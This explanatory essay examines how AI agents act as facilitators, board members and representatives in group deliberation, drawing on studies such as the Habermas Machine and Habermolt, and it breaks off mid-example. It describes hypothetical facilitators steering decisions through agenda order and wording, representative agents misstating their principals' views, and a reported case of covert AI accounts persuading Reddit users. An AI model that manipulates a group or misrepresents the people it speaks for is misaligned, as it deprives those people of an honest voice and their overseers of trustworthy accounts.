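# How AI agents could influence group deliberation and decisions over time

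## Deliberation, and the roles AI agents take in it

A group deliberates when its members reach a decision by exchanging reasons that can change what they want. Juries, company boards and citizens' assemblies all deliberate. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public study a question, hear experts and recommend an answer to a government. Until recently every participant was human, but researchers and companies now place AI agents in such groups to run the discussion, sit as members or speak for people who are absent.

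In an invented example, nine residents sit on a neighbourhood budget panel that meets once a month for a year to divide public money among local projects. An AI agent acts as facilitator. It drafts the agenda, prompts quiet members and writes the summary. Three residents work shifts and often miss meetings, so each sends a representative agent, a program that speaks and ranks options on that resident's behalf.

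### Deliberation, voting, bargaining and polling

In deliberation, people offer reasons that can change each other's preferences. Suppose the nine-member panel has to choose between a road crossing and a youth club in March. Deliberation starts when a resident reports that cars hit two children at the junction last winter, and someone who came to support the youth club changes her mind. If members only raise their hands, they are voting, which counts the preferences they already have. Bargaining also leaves preferences unchanged. A resident who wants the crossing may promise to support the club in April in return for help now, without either side thinking better of the other's project. A pollster would record each member's answer separately, but the panel would not reach a decision. Most real meetings mix these activities. The panel may argue for an hour, trade a little and then vote.

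An AI agent that only votes adds one vote to the count, but an agent that gives reasons, or chooses which reasons go into the summary, can change how other members vote.

Theorists have valued deliberation for several reasons. According to *The language of opinion change on social media*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that democracy needs a shared understanding that people reach through rational argument. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen argued in a 1989 essay that a democratic outcome is legitimate if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, turned deliberation into a procedure called the deliberative poll. A representative sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated small groups and then answers the questionnaire again. The change in their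 answers indicates how the public's views might change if people had time to deliberate.

Fishkin wanted political equality, broad participation and real deliberation, but he argued that institutions tend to achieve two of these at the expense of the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this "trilemma" with examples. A mass vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but voters don't have to think hard. An online forum can let many people argue, but organised interests and unequal access skew who gets heard. A deliberative poll protects equal voice and careful discussion, but is difficult to extend to large groups.

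Critics doubted that even small, careful deliberations give people an equal voice. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders pointed to research on American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and to lead. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that deliberation rewards calm, general, orderly argument, which comes more easily to some people than to others. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as contributions too. Some later researchers thought software could help. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* describes agents that manage speaking time and encourage members to take part. This existing inequality is also the baseline for judging any AI agent, since the budget panel's nine members would not have an equal voice even without an agent.

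### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. After training on a very large body of writing and adjustment with human feedback, it can answer questions, summarise a debate or draft a motion. An AI agent is a language model set up to act over many steps. Software gives the model instructions and tools, such as web search or calendar access, and runs it again after each step with the latest result added to its input.

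Everything the model takes into account at a given moment has to fit in its context, the text it receives as input. For the panel's facilitator, that might be its instructions, the meeting's agenda and the transcript so far. Tessler and colleagues estimate that the largest contexts grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. But a model on its own carries nothing over from one meeting to the next. That requires stored memory, which consists of notes or transcripts that the software saves in a file or database and later copies back into the context. If the facilitator mentions in April what a resident said in January, that is because a program saved the remark, or a summary of it, and retrieved it.

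Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) sorts the uses of AI agents in deliberation by how many humans remain: AI that supports human deliberation, AI that takes part beside humans, and AI that replaces them. For questions of influence, sorting agents by their position relative to the group is more useful. An agent may run the discussion as a facilitator, take positions in it as a member, stand in for one person as a representative agent, or address the members from outside.

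### Facilitators, and the Habermas Machine

A facilitator runs the discussion and has no vote. According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Lloyds Banking Group in April 2026 became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of large London-listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom. Executives and directors reportedly use the agent for agenda planning and for analysis before high-level meetings. These tasks are only part of a facilitator's job and take place before the discussion starts. On Stanford's platform for online deliberative polls, software moderates the discussion itself, and participants in a 2023 evaluation rated its sessions about as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures.

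The best-documented system in this role is older and narrower. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built what they called the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. It works like this:

1. Each member of a small group, of up to five people, writes a short opinion with reasons on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
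2. One language model, the generative model, drafts many candidate statements of the group's common ground, for example 32 of them.
3. Another model, the reward model, takes each member's written opinion and predicts how much that member would agree with each draft. The predictions give every member a predicted ranking of the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule and passes the leading drafts to the group, whose members then rank them for real.
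5. Members write critiques of the winning statement. The machine drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, the members rank those, and at the end they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. For each pair of drafts A and B, it counts how many members rank A above B, and a draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. When majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and A finishes ahead of B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. In a 2022 predecessor, the team had tried adding up how strongly each person approved of each draft. With rankings, a member gains less by overstating her enthusiasm.

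The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin, in 56% of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The human mediators were people playing that role for the study, and they needed minutes where the machine needed seconds. The more striking result is that groups ended less divided after machine-mediated rounds, while unmediated discussion did not reduce disagreement. The researchers also examined which components of the system mattered and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

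They also checked for unfairness. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements, which drew on the critiques, gave minority opinions more weight than that. They found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and shifts in participants' views. This result is reassuring, but only for one short procedure with one set of questions. Other experiments have measured facilitators steering a group.

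By 2026 several of the same researchers had written a longer assessment that was hopeful but specific about what they had not solved. Tessler and colleagues see large groups as the main opportunity, because no human mediator can read a thousand opinions and merge them. They sketch a scheme in which 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements it produces at every level. The researchers worry that statements for very large groups may be bland, or may rest on opinions the model made up, without anyone being able to tell.

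Some of their other doubts concern use over months. The machine relies on people stating their views sincerely, and participants who use it repeatedly may learn how to manipulate the result. It is also unclear whether good faith would survive real political stakes, or who should train and run the system. Members exchange text only with the machine, never with one another, which protects them from social pressure but removes much of what builds trust between them. *Computation and Deliberation*, an outside commentary in Communications of the ACM, makes the same point. It accepts the statistics but asks that AI strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The point has some force for the budget panel, whose nine members have to go on living near each other.

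### Members, and the company boards that have seated them

A member takes its own positions in the discussion and may have a vote. The clearest example is SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, which sits on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The fund controls assets worth around 40% of the country's GDP, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests*. In Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), the fund announced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, with a joining date of 26 September 2025, but not as one of the four independent directors, who are all human.

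SKAI had taken part in six meetings by early January 2026. The fund's managing director for digitalisation, Ablaikhan Ospanov, told a government briefing that each meeting covers three to seven items and that SKAI gives a conclusion on each, which determines its vote. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reported that SKAI had voted in favour of nearly everything, as had the other members. Votes that match everyone else's don't change the outcome, so if SKAI has influenced the board at all, it has probably done so through its conclusions. Nobody appears to have measured that influence.

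The vote's legal standing is doubtful. Kazakhstan's financial regulator wrote in reply to an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, regardless of who owns the company, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* in January 2026. Birchall reported in November of that year that SKAI was still on the board as a pilot.

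Aiden Insight, the system at the Abu Dhabi investment company IHC, is a non-voting observer whose tasks include risk assessment and compliance monitoring (Fortune, 2024). It can still take positions. When the board met to discuss results for the first quarter of 2025, version 2.0 recommended better tax planning and a stronger focus on information technology and AI, according to a company press release on Zawya.

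Few other cases are documented beyond these two. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but called the practice "very uncommon". Such claims warrant some caution because companies like to announce a first. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* says Vital, an algorithm that a Hong Kong venture fund adopted in 2014, had voting rights on investment decisions, whereas Fortune describes it only as something the board used to reach more "logical decisions".

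### Representatives and outsiders

A representative agent speaks, ranks or votes for a particular person, its principal. Its mandate is what it may say and decide, and for how long. Agents on the Habermolt platform, for example, deliberate for their users. In earlier work on the idea, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals and tested how well the models predicted the same people's choices on proposals left out of the training data.

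The Habermas Machine uses a small part of the same idea, because its reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The members are present and then rank the leading drafts themselves, so a wrong prediction does them little harm as long as a draft they like is among those. Tessler and colleagues would go further and show people the predictions so that they can correct them. The shift worker on the budget panel is absent, so if her agent misjudges what she thinks of the youth club, the other eight hear the mistake as her opinion, and she may find out from the minutes or not at all.

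An outsider agent addresses a group's members without having a place in the group. For example, a builder hoping to win the contract for the crossing might have an agent write to each resident in the week before the vote. Carnegie Council notes that AI agents already take part in informal political talk online, sometimes without the other people's knowledge. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum makes no collective decisions, so the case shows only that an undisclosed agent can get people who are weighing reasons to consider its arguments.

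### What a year adds to a meeting

A round with the Habermas Machine took about 15 minutes per question, but real deliberation can take much longer. Tessler and colleagues open with the example of the American rules for allocating donor kidneys, which patients, doctors and the public helped to rewrite over 20 years.

Over such long periods, memory becomes a source of influence. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as analysing the history of decisions since 2008, for the sake of "continuity". The longest-serving human on the board joined in July 2020, so when a question depends on what the board decided in 2012 and why, the directors may have little besides the files and SKAI's account of them. The same could happen on the budget panel within months, since by October most residents will remember January's discussion only vaguely and the facilitator's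 summary will be the version they can look up.

Participants also acquire reputations. After six fair summaries, the residents may stop checking, which saves time but lets an unfair summary go unnoticed. If a representative agent has misreported its principal once, others may discount its later points, including the good ones.

AI may also change directors' habits. Joanne McEnteggart, of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, told Birchall that a director she has known for years now asks questions the director would never have asked before. McEnteggart attributes the change to AI and welcomes it. Freebairn instead fears a new groupthink among directors who lean on a tool that few of them understand. Both views rest on impressions, and both could be true of the same board.

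Finally, earlier decisions affect later ones. Once the panel has paid for the crossing in March, it has less money for everything else, and a footpath that leads to the crossing looks like better value in June. If the facilitator's wording tipped the March vote, it still affects the June decision, even though the residents may have good reasons for what they choose then. A 15-minute experiment cannot show whether such an effect grows over twelve meetings, fades, or is noticed and reversed.

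## What an agent needs to take part for months

For a single meeting, the shift worker on the budget panel could brief her representative agent in a few sentences and read the minutes the next day, but twelve meetings require more. The agent has to remember what she wants, know what it may decide without her, and stay quiet when it has none of her views to contribute. It also has to change its position when she changes her mind, and keep representing her after its provider replaces its underlying language model. She has to be able to see what it did in her name and correct its mistakes.

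Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users, is a working attempt at most of this. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and early results. By late May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Whether an agent represents someone well depends on what representation is, and political theorists give two conflicting answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow the preferences of the people who sent them, from trustees, who follow their own judgement about what is best. In the classic defence of the trustee, the eighteenth-century British politician Edmund Burke told Bristol's voters that once they have chosen a member, "he is not a member of Bristol, but he is a member of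 Parliament".

Suppose the shift worker tells her agent in January that she wants the youth club funded, and in May the panel learns that the club's building needs a new roof. A delegate agent still votes for the club, while a trustee agent might drop it because the money would do more good elsewhere. She could see either choice as faithful or as a betrayal.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin wrote in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Burke thought of interests as objective and not attached to particular people. That helps explain why he thought a member of Parliament could serve an interest without taking instructions from anyone who had it. The same idea is riskier in an AI agent, because its judgement about its principal's interest comes from the model's training, and the other two absent residents may have agents that run on the same model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia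 of Philosophy, Pitkin also argued that theorists should not try to reconcile the conflicting demands on representatives. If she was right, engineering can't settle whether an agent should follow instructions or use its own judgement, and each principal has to say which she wants, perhaps item by item.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, turned faithfulness into a mathematical target. They start with a person who has preferences over outcomes and a behaviour, meaning the probability that she says any given thing in any given situation. A mechanism, such as the Habermas Machine, takes what everyone says and produces an outcome. An obvious target would be an agent with exactly her behaviour, a digital clone. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict in one way, because many differences in wording have no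 effect on the outcome. It is also too lax in another, since matching her one utterance at a time ignores how small errors compound over several rounds. They compare results instead:

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \text{person speaks}\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \text{agent speaks}\big]\Big)$$

Here ω is the outcome, Q gives each participant's payoff from it, and L measures the gap between the expected payoffs with the person and with the agent. The score is the largest value of L across all the mechanisms τ and payoff functions Q under consideration, so a perfect representative scores zero.

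This target is much closer to the delegate than to the trustee. The payoffs have to be equal, so an agent that won the shift worker a better result than she would have won for herself would miss the target. One weakness is that if her own contribution would not have changed the outcome, an agent that says something irrelevant, or nothing, also meets the target.

Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 people who had taken part in the Habermas Machine research. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to take a participant's original opinion and write her critique of a draft statement. They then tested the models on 462 people whose data had not been used in training. When the trained models' critiques replaced the real ones, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, whereas critiques from untrained versions lowered it significantly.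 But when an agent replaced only one member of the group, the final statements differed little between good agents and bad ones, according to a separate model that compared them. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tends to disregard outlier critiques. An agent could therefore badly misrepresent someone with an unusual view and still score well.

Another language model predicted the agreement, so no participant judged her own agent. The experiment also covered only the critique, and people still wrote the opinions. Jarrett and colleagues intend such agents for simulating group decisions and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

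### The record of a person's views

Without a record of the shift worker's views, her agent can only give the answer the language model would give for anybody. On Habermolt, the agent starts this record by interviewing its user, one question at a time. It saves what seems worth keeping in a free-text document, its memory. It takes this memory into every deliberation and uses it to write a short opinion when it joins. If the user herself sends it to a deliberation, it first interviews her about the topic.

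Low and colleagues compared these routes by measuring how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares texts by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while opinions that followed a topic interview averaged 0.649. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, averaged 0.747, so the similarity is probably not specific to one model. Low and colleagues suspect that it comes from the model prior, the position a model tends to give by default.

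Longer profiles did not make agents' opinions more distinctive. If anything, agents with longer profiles wrote slightly more typical opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.15 between a profile's length and its opinion's similarity to the others.

These figures need some care because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, against 766 from memory, and people who sit through an interview on a subject may hold more unusual views about it. Similar opinions may also be accurate, since users may really agree. Low and colleagues say that nearly all the agents in that extreme deliberation had a substantial memory, but their threshold was 200 characters, about two sentences. Still, the results fit the simple explanation that general knowledge of a person is little help in predicting her view on a particular question. Before the March vote, the shift worker's agent would do better to ask her about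 the crossing than to infer her view from her fondness for parks.

### The mandate, and when to stay silent

Even with a good record to work from, an agent needs limits on what it may do. The shift worker might be happy for her agent to rank park benches but not to commit half the year's budget, and what she allowed in January may not cover a question that first comes up in September. Without limits, the agent could use a passing remark as grounds for a vote on any question. Her mandate therefore needs to specify what it covers, when the agent must ask her, and when it expires.

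Habermolt's agents have a broad mandate. Each user sets a "heartbeat", which is how often their agent wakes up and reviews the open deliberations. The agent joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, submits an opinion and a ranking, and may write a statement for the group. It can also start a deliberation of its own. Low and colleagues point out that users need not be aware of most of the deliberations their agents contribute to. This lets the platform grow without being limited by its users' time, but it leaves the same agent to decide both whether it knows enough to contribute and what to say.

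An agent also needs a rule for abstaining. If it invents an opinion, it misrepresents its principal and makes the group look more representative than it is. The panel's minutes would show nine residents taking part when only six had expressed a view. Under Habermolt's instructions, agents should say they have no clear position when the profile gives no clear signal. But they must also make a clear claim in the first sentence and avoid "however" and other hedges, which makes it hard to represent a user who is mildly in favour of something. Exaggeration was a recurring complaint when users objected to what their agents had written, and the ban on hedging is a plausible cause. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure.

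An agent can also do harm by staying silent. The shift worker may be the only resident who knows how dark the junction is at five in the morning, and if her agent doesn't mention it, the panel will decide without that information.

### Passing on what the others do not know

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents can pool information that each holds only in part. Its benchmark has 180 tasks of three kinds. In 60 of them, two agents plan a menu for two guests. Each agent knows roughly half of the ingredients in stock and how much one of the guests would value each dish. Another 60 tasks replace those values with incomplete descriptions of both guests, including their diets and allergies. In the remaining 60, three agents divide up jobs under limits on time, money and other resources, and one of them, the leader, makes the final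 decision.

The agents talk for up to six rounds. Their score is the value of their decision as a percentage of the value of the best possible one, and a decision that breaks a constraint, such as using more flour than there is, scores zero. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also had a single agent make the decision with all the information. The table shows results for three of the seven models, working without calculation tools.

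| Model | Menu from numbers: group / alone | Menu from descriptions: group / alone | Dividing jobs: group / alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, plans a good menu when it has all the facts, but almost never does when two copies each have some of the facts and must exchange them. GPT-5.1 does well with numerical information, but its score falls by more than a third when the information comes as descriptions of people, which is mostly what a representative agent would have.

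Some of the failures were counting errors, such as assuming there was more of an ingredient than was in stock or miscounting shared resources. Others came from ignoring a good answer. In one condition, the agents could use a solver, a program that calculates the best decision from the facts they give it. In the job tasks, the solver's last proposals to GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 on average, but the agents' final decisions scored 76.1 and never matched the solver's.

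Talking helped in some cases. GPT-4.1-mini did better as a group than alone at dividing jobs. Wang and colleagues describe a single agent that calculated that one worker would need seven hours, noted the six-hour limit, and assigned the jobs anyway. In the group version of the same task, that worker's agent refused. The researchers also gave every agent the complete information before the group talked. All four models tested this way scored higher than they had alone, so the discussion itself was useful and much of the loss came from failing to share the facts.

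The scores probably understate what current models can do, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning and the GPT-5.1 version dates from November 2025. But the test was easy in another respect, because all the agents in a group were copies of one model and had the same goal. On the budget panel, by contrast, an agent that wants the youth club has a reason not to mention the dark junction.

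### Revising the group's result

In September the shift worker changes to day shifts and no longer cares whether the library stays open late. If her agent cannot revise its position, the panel will go on counting a preference she has dropped. The group's result must also change when the agent revises its position.

Habermolt handles this by having no rounds. An agent can join at any time and can write a new candidate statement if it finds an important position missing. All the agents rank the statements, and the site recalculates the winner whenever something changes. Like the Habermas Machine, it uses the Schulze method, which compares chains of head-to-head wins when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

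In an invented example, nine agents on the panel rank four statements about how to spend the autumn money:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Playground | Trees | Library | Benches |
| 2 | Playground | Benches | Library | Trees |
| 2 | Trees | Benches | Library | Playground |
| 3 | Library | Playground | Trees | Benches |

The library proposal beats each of the others by 5 to 4, so it wins outright. An agent then adds a fifth statement that rewords the library proposal. Habermolt inserts a new statement at the median rank of every existing ranking, here between second and third place.

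Six agents had ranked the library third, so its new wording now beats the old wording by 6 to 3, although nobody has compared the two. The playground beats the new wording by 7 to 2, and the old wording still beats the playground by 5 to 4, so the majorities run in a circle. The chain from the playground through the new wording to the old wording has victories with 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. The chain back, from the old wording straight to the playground, has strength 5. The playground therefore finishes ahead of the old wording. It also finishes ahead of the other three statements, so it wins, although no agent has changed its mind.

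*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) proves that the method resists "clones", similar options that someone enters to influence the result. The proof assumes that voters rank a clone next to the original, as the agents would have done here if they had read the new statement. The median rule puts the new statement somewhere else. Low and colleagues call the median an unbiased starting position, which the agents can adjust at later heartbeats. But they also found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which they list among the signs that revision is rare. A provisional position may well stay where it is. How often this has changed a winner on Habermolt is unknown.

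They write that they chose the median because the Schulze method requires complete rankings. Schulze's own version allows voters to leave options unranked and places those below all the ranked ones. This would have kept the library in first place in the example, but it would start every new statement at the bottom. A third possibility is to leave a new statement out of the count until enough agents have ranked it.

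Low and colleagues also compared ten methods of producing a statement, using ten deliberations and two language models as judges. To assess representativeness, the judges used each agent's profile and opinion to choose between the method's statement and a baseline that a model had written in a single step. To assess actionability, they scored statements from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

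| Method | Preferred to baseline: GPT-5.4-mini / Claude Haiku 4.5 | Actionability: GPT-5.4-mini / Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Single step, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representative and actionable statements trade off. This is plausible, since most residents would support safer streets, but some will drop out once the statement names a junction, a sum and a deadline. However, the two judges disagreed about whether specificity made statements less representative. They compared the more specific statement with a baseline from the same single-step method with a weaker demand for specifics. GPT-5.4-mini judged the more specific statement more representative in only 26% of comparisons, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%. Neither judge is a user, so it is hard to know which was closer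 to the truth. Low and colleagues suggest that a platform could rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. On the panel, the residents would then need to approve the rewrite, since they are likely to disagree about the added details.

### Inspection and correction

If the shift worker cannot check what her agent said, its mistakes become her recorded opinion. Habermolt lets users open any contribution and edit it, withdraw it, or ask the agent to rewrite it. Because users are absent when their agents act, the site also sends them a weekly email. A language model compares each action the user hasn't reviewed with the agent's memory of her, scores the risk that it misrepresents her, and puts the riskiest one at the top of the email. But if the memory itself is wrong, an opinion that agrees with it will look safe.

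Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their opinions as submitted, or may never have checked them. Low and colleagues examined 12 cases in which a user had told the agent what was wrong, and 9 of them ended with a saved change. About half of these complaints followed an email that flagged risky contributions, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often agents misrepresent their users.

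Besides complaining about exaggeration, users said their agents left out considerations they cared about or wrote in jargon. "I don't even know what this is saying", one replied. Asking for a rewrite did not always help. One user objected to an argument by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent agreed that it had failed but still concluded in favour of a world government, and the user gave up.

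A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which changes what it says in future but not what it has already said in other deliberations. The user has to find and fix those earlier contributions one by one, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. The problem is worse on the budget panel, because an error from February that the shift worker notices in June may have influenced four months of decisions, and the panel has already spent some of the money.

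The site also cannot distinguish a user correcting a mistake from one who has changed her mind. The panel has a reason to look at the February vote again if the agent misrepresented the shift worker's views then, but not if she changed her mind in June. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which it was when she makes the change. They also suggest dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each contribution to the entries it came from, to show which contributions relied on an entry that is later corrected.

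### When the underlying model changes

A panel that meets for a year may outlast the model its agents started with. An agent's memory is text, so it survives the change, but the new model may respond to it differently. In an example from Jarrett and colleagues, a participant in a discussion of a wealth tax accepted some tax but feared that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The larger of the researchers' two trained models wrote a critique that kept this worry. The smaller one, trained on the same data, wrote that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well". If the shift worker's provider made a similar switch to save money, her agent could stop raising her objection even though her file hadn't changed.

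Changing the model can also change an agent's competence. Wang and colleagues recorded a group score of 95.6 for GPT-5.1 and 4.8 for Qwen3-32B on the menu tasks with numbers, using the same software and instructions for both. An upgrade should improve competence, but a more capable model can still interpret a vague note in the agent's memory differently from its predecessor.

Habermolt accepts agents that run on different models, but Low and colleagues compared the opinions of different users' agents, not those of one user's agent before and after a change of model. How far a switch moves an agent's positions is therefore an open question. A provider could check this cheaply before switching by running both models on the questions the shift worker has already answered and on the panel's past agenda items. It would then show her every case in which the new model takes a different position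 or ranks the options differently. Going by the target that Jarrett and colleagues propose, the first cases to show her are those in which the panel's decision would have changed. Until she has looked at those, the agent should keep to the positions she knows about.

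## Agenda-setting: who decides what the group decides

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and options a group considers, in what order and in what words. A facilitator has no vote, so any influence it has on the budget panel's decisions comes mostly through the agenda.

In a hypothetical March meeting, the facilitator has six chances to influence what the panel decides. It asks how to make the junction safer instead of what the neighbourhood needs most. It lists a crossing and speed bumps as options but leaves out closing the road to cars. It schedules the vote on the crossing before the discussion of the youth club. It chooses the wording, and a "£40,000 crossing" may attract less support than a "crossing that prevents injuries". It summarises an hour of talk on one page, leaving out most of what people said. Finally, it drafts the motion that the others amend, much as the Habermas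 Machine writes the statements that its users rank. Residents can object at every point, but only if they notice what is missing.

Somebody has to do these jobs, and human chairs do them too. The important questions are how far an agent's choices move the decision, in which direction, and whether the group can tell that this is happening.

### Power over what nobody discusses

In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way in disputed decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "The Two Faces of Power" (1962) that people also exercise power when they confine public discussion to issues that are harmless to them, and that Dahl's method misses the disputes this prevents. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes added a third form of power, shaping what people want so that they never develop a grievance.

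On the budget panel, a resident who wins the vote on the crossing has power in Dahl's sense. If a proposal to close the road never reaches the agenda, whoever kept it off has the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described. The residents would be subject to power in Lukes's sense if, after a year of summaries about value for money, they no longer thought of a youth club as something a budget could pay for.

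Critics objected that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen, and that every group leaves countless things undiscussed. The objection applies less to software than to a human committee, because a developer can record which items an AI facilitator considered and dropped, and can run the same model on the same transcript many times to see what else it might have listed. Lukes's third form of power remains hard to test, because it requires a claim about what the residents would have wanted without that influence.

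*Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the filtering effect of questions mathematically. It represents a person's agenda by the differences between outcomes that she considers relevant. Suppose the proposals for the junction are either cheap or expensive, and either very safe or only slightly safer than now, which makes four kinds. A resident who cares only about cost sorts them into two classes and treats all proposals within a class as equivalent. A resident who cares only about safety also sorts them into two classes, but divides them differently. If the panel adopts both agendas, it can tell all four kinds apart. If it keeps only the distinctions that both residents make, it has none left, and all four kinds look the same. A facilitator that limits its summary to what everyone agrees is important could therefore leave out each person's main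 concern.

*When Models Choose the Question* (Hong and Yoon, 2026) provides some evidence on what language models do when they choose the question themselves. Hong and Yoon gave groups of three or seven AI agents a chapter from a philosophical novel for children. In each of 576 sessions, the agents proposed questions independently, discussed and reworded them, and then voted for one. The share of questions that offered two explicit alternatives rose by 45.4 percentage points after discussion, and 69.1% of the winning questions had this form. In the three chapters where Hong and Yoon analysed which passages the agents used, the agents drew most on those that already named a philosophical issue, and less on events whose meaning the text left open.

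One agent in each group had no instructions about its values, while the others were told to lean towards an excess or a deficiency of some trait. The agent without these instructions wrote only 16.7% of the winning questions, compared with about 29% expected from a random draw, but it wrote 46.2% of the winning conclusions in the final stage. A group that checks only who wrote its conclusion could therefore miss who decided what the discussion was about.

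No humans took part in the experiment, so it cannot show whether people would narrow their questions less. For the panel, though, "the crossing or the youth club?" would be a poor way to put the March question if the money could pay for a cheaper version of each, because it leaves out that option.

### Picking the winner by ordering the votes

Even with a fixed list of options, the order of votes can decide the result. Suppose three residents form a working group and rank three ways to spend some money:

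| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Parks | Roads | Library |
| Ben | Roads | Library | Parks |
| Cara | Library | Parks | Roads |

Ana and Cara prefer parks to roads, so parks beat roads by 2 to 1. Ana and Ben prefer roads to the library, so roads beat the library by 2 to 1. But Ben and Cara prefer the library to parks, so the library beats parks by 2 to 1. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is consistent.

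Now suppose the group votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with parks against roads, parks win and then lose to the library. If it starts with roads against the library, roads win and then lose to parks. If it starts with the library against parks, the library wins and then loses to roads. The option that enters last always wins. A facilitator that favours the library can get it chosen just by suggesting that the group settle parks and roads first, which sounds like a harmless way to save time.

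The group could rank all three options at once, as agents do on Habermolt, so there would be no order of votes to control. But the Schulze method would declare a three-way tie here because all three victories are equally large, so the group would still need a rule to break the tie.

### How far an agenda can lead a group

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), by the political scientist Richard McKelvey, shows that majority votes can circle among far more than three options. The result applies to options that vary along two or more dimensions, such as an amount of money for roads and another for parks. Each voter has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. Unless the ideal combinations happen to balance in a special way, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, so whoever chooses the series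 can choose the final outcome.

McKelvey later weakened the assumptions in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), requiring only that each voter's preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The final option can even be Pareto dominated, meaning that another available option would be better for somebody and worse for nobody.

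For example, suppose Ana wants £10,000 for roads and £10,000 for parks, Ben wants £20,000 and £10,000, and Cara wants £15,000 and £19,000. The table shows how far each of four proposals is from each resident's ideal, in thousands of pounds. Each resident prefers smaller distances.

| Proposal (roads, parks) | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000, £14,000 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| £15,000, £7,000 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
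| £24,000, £13,000 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| £6,000, £23,000 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 9.8 |

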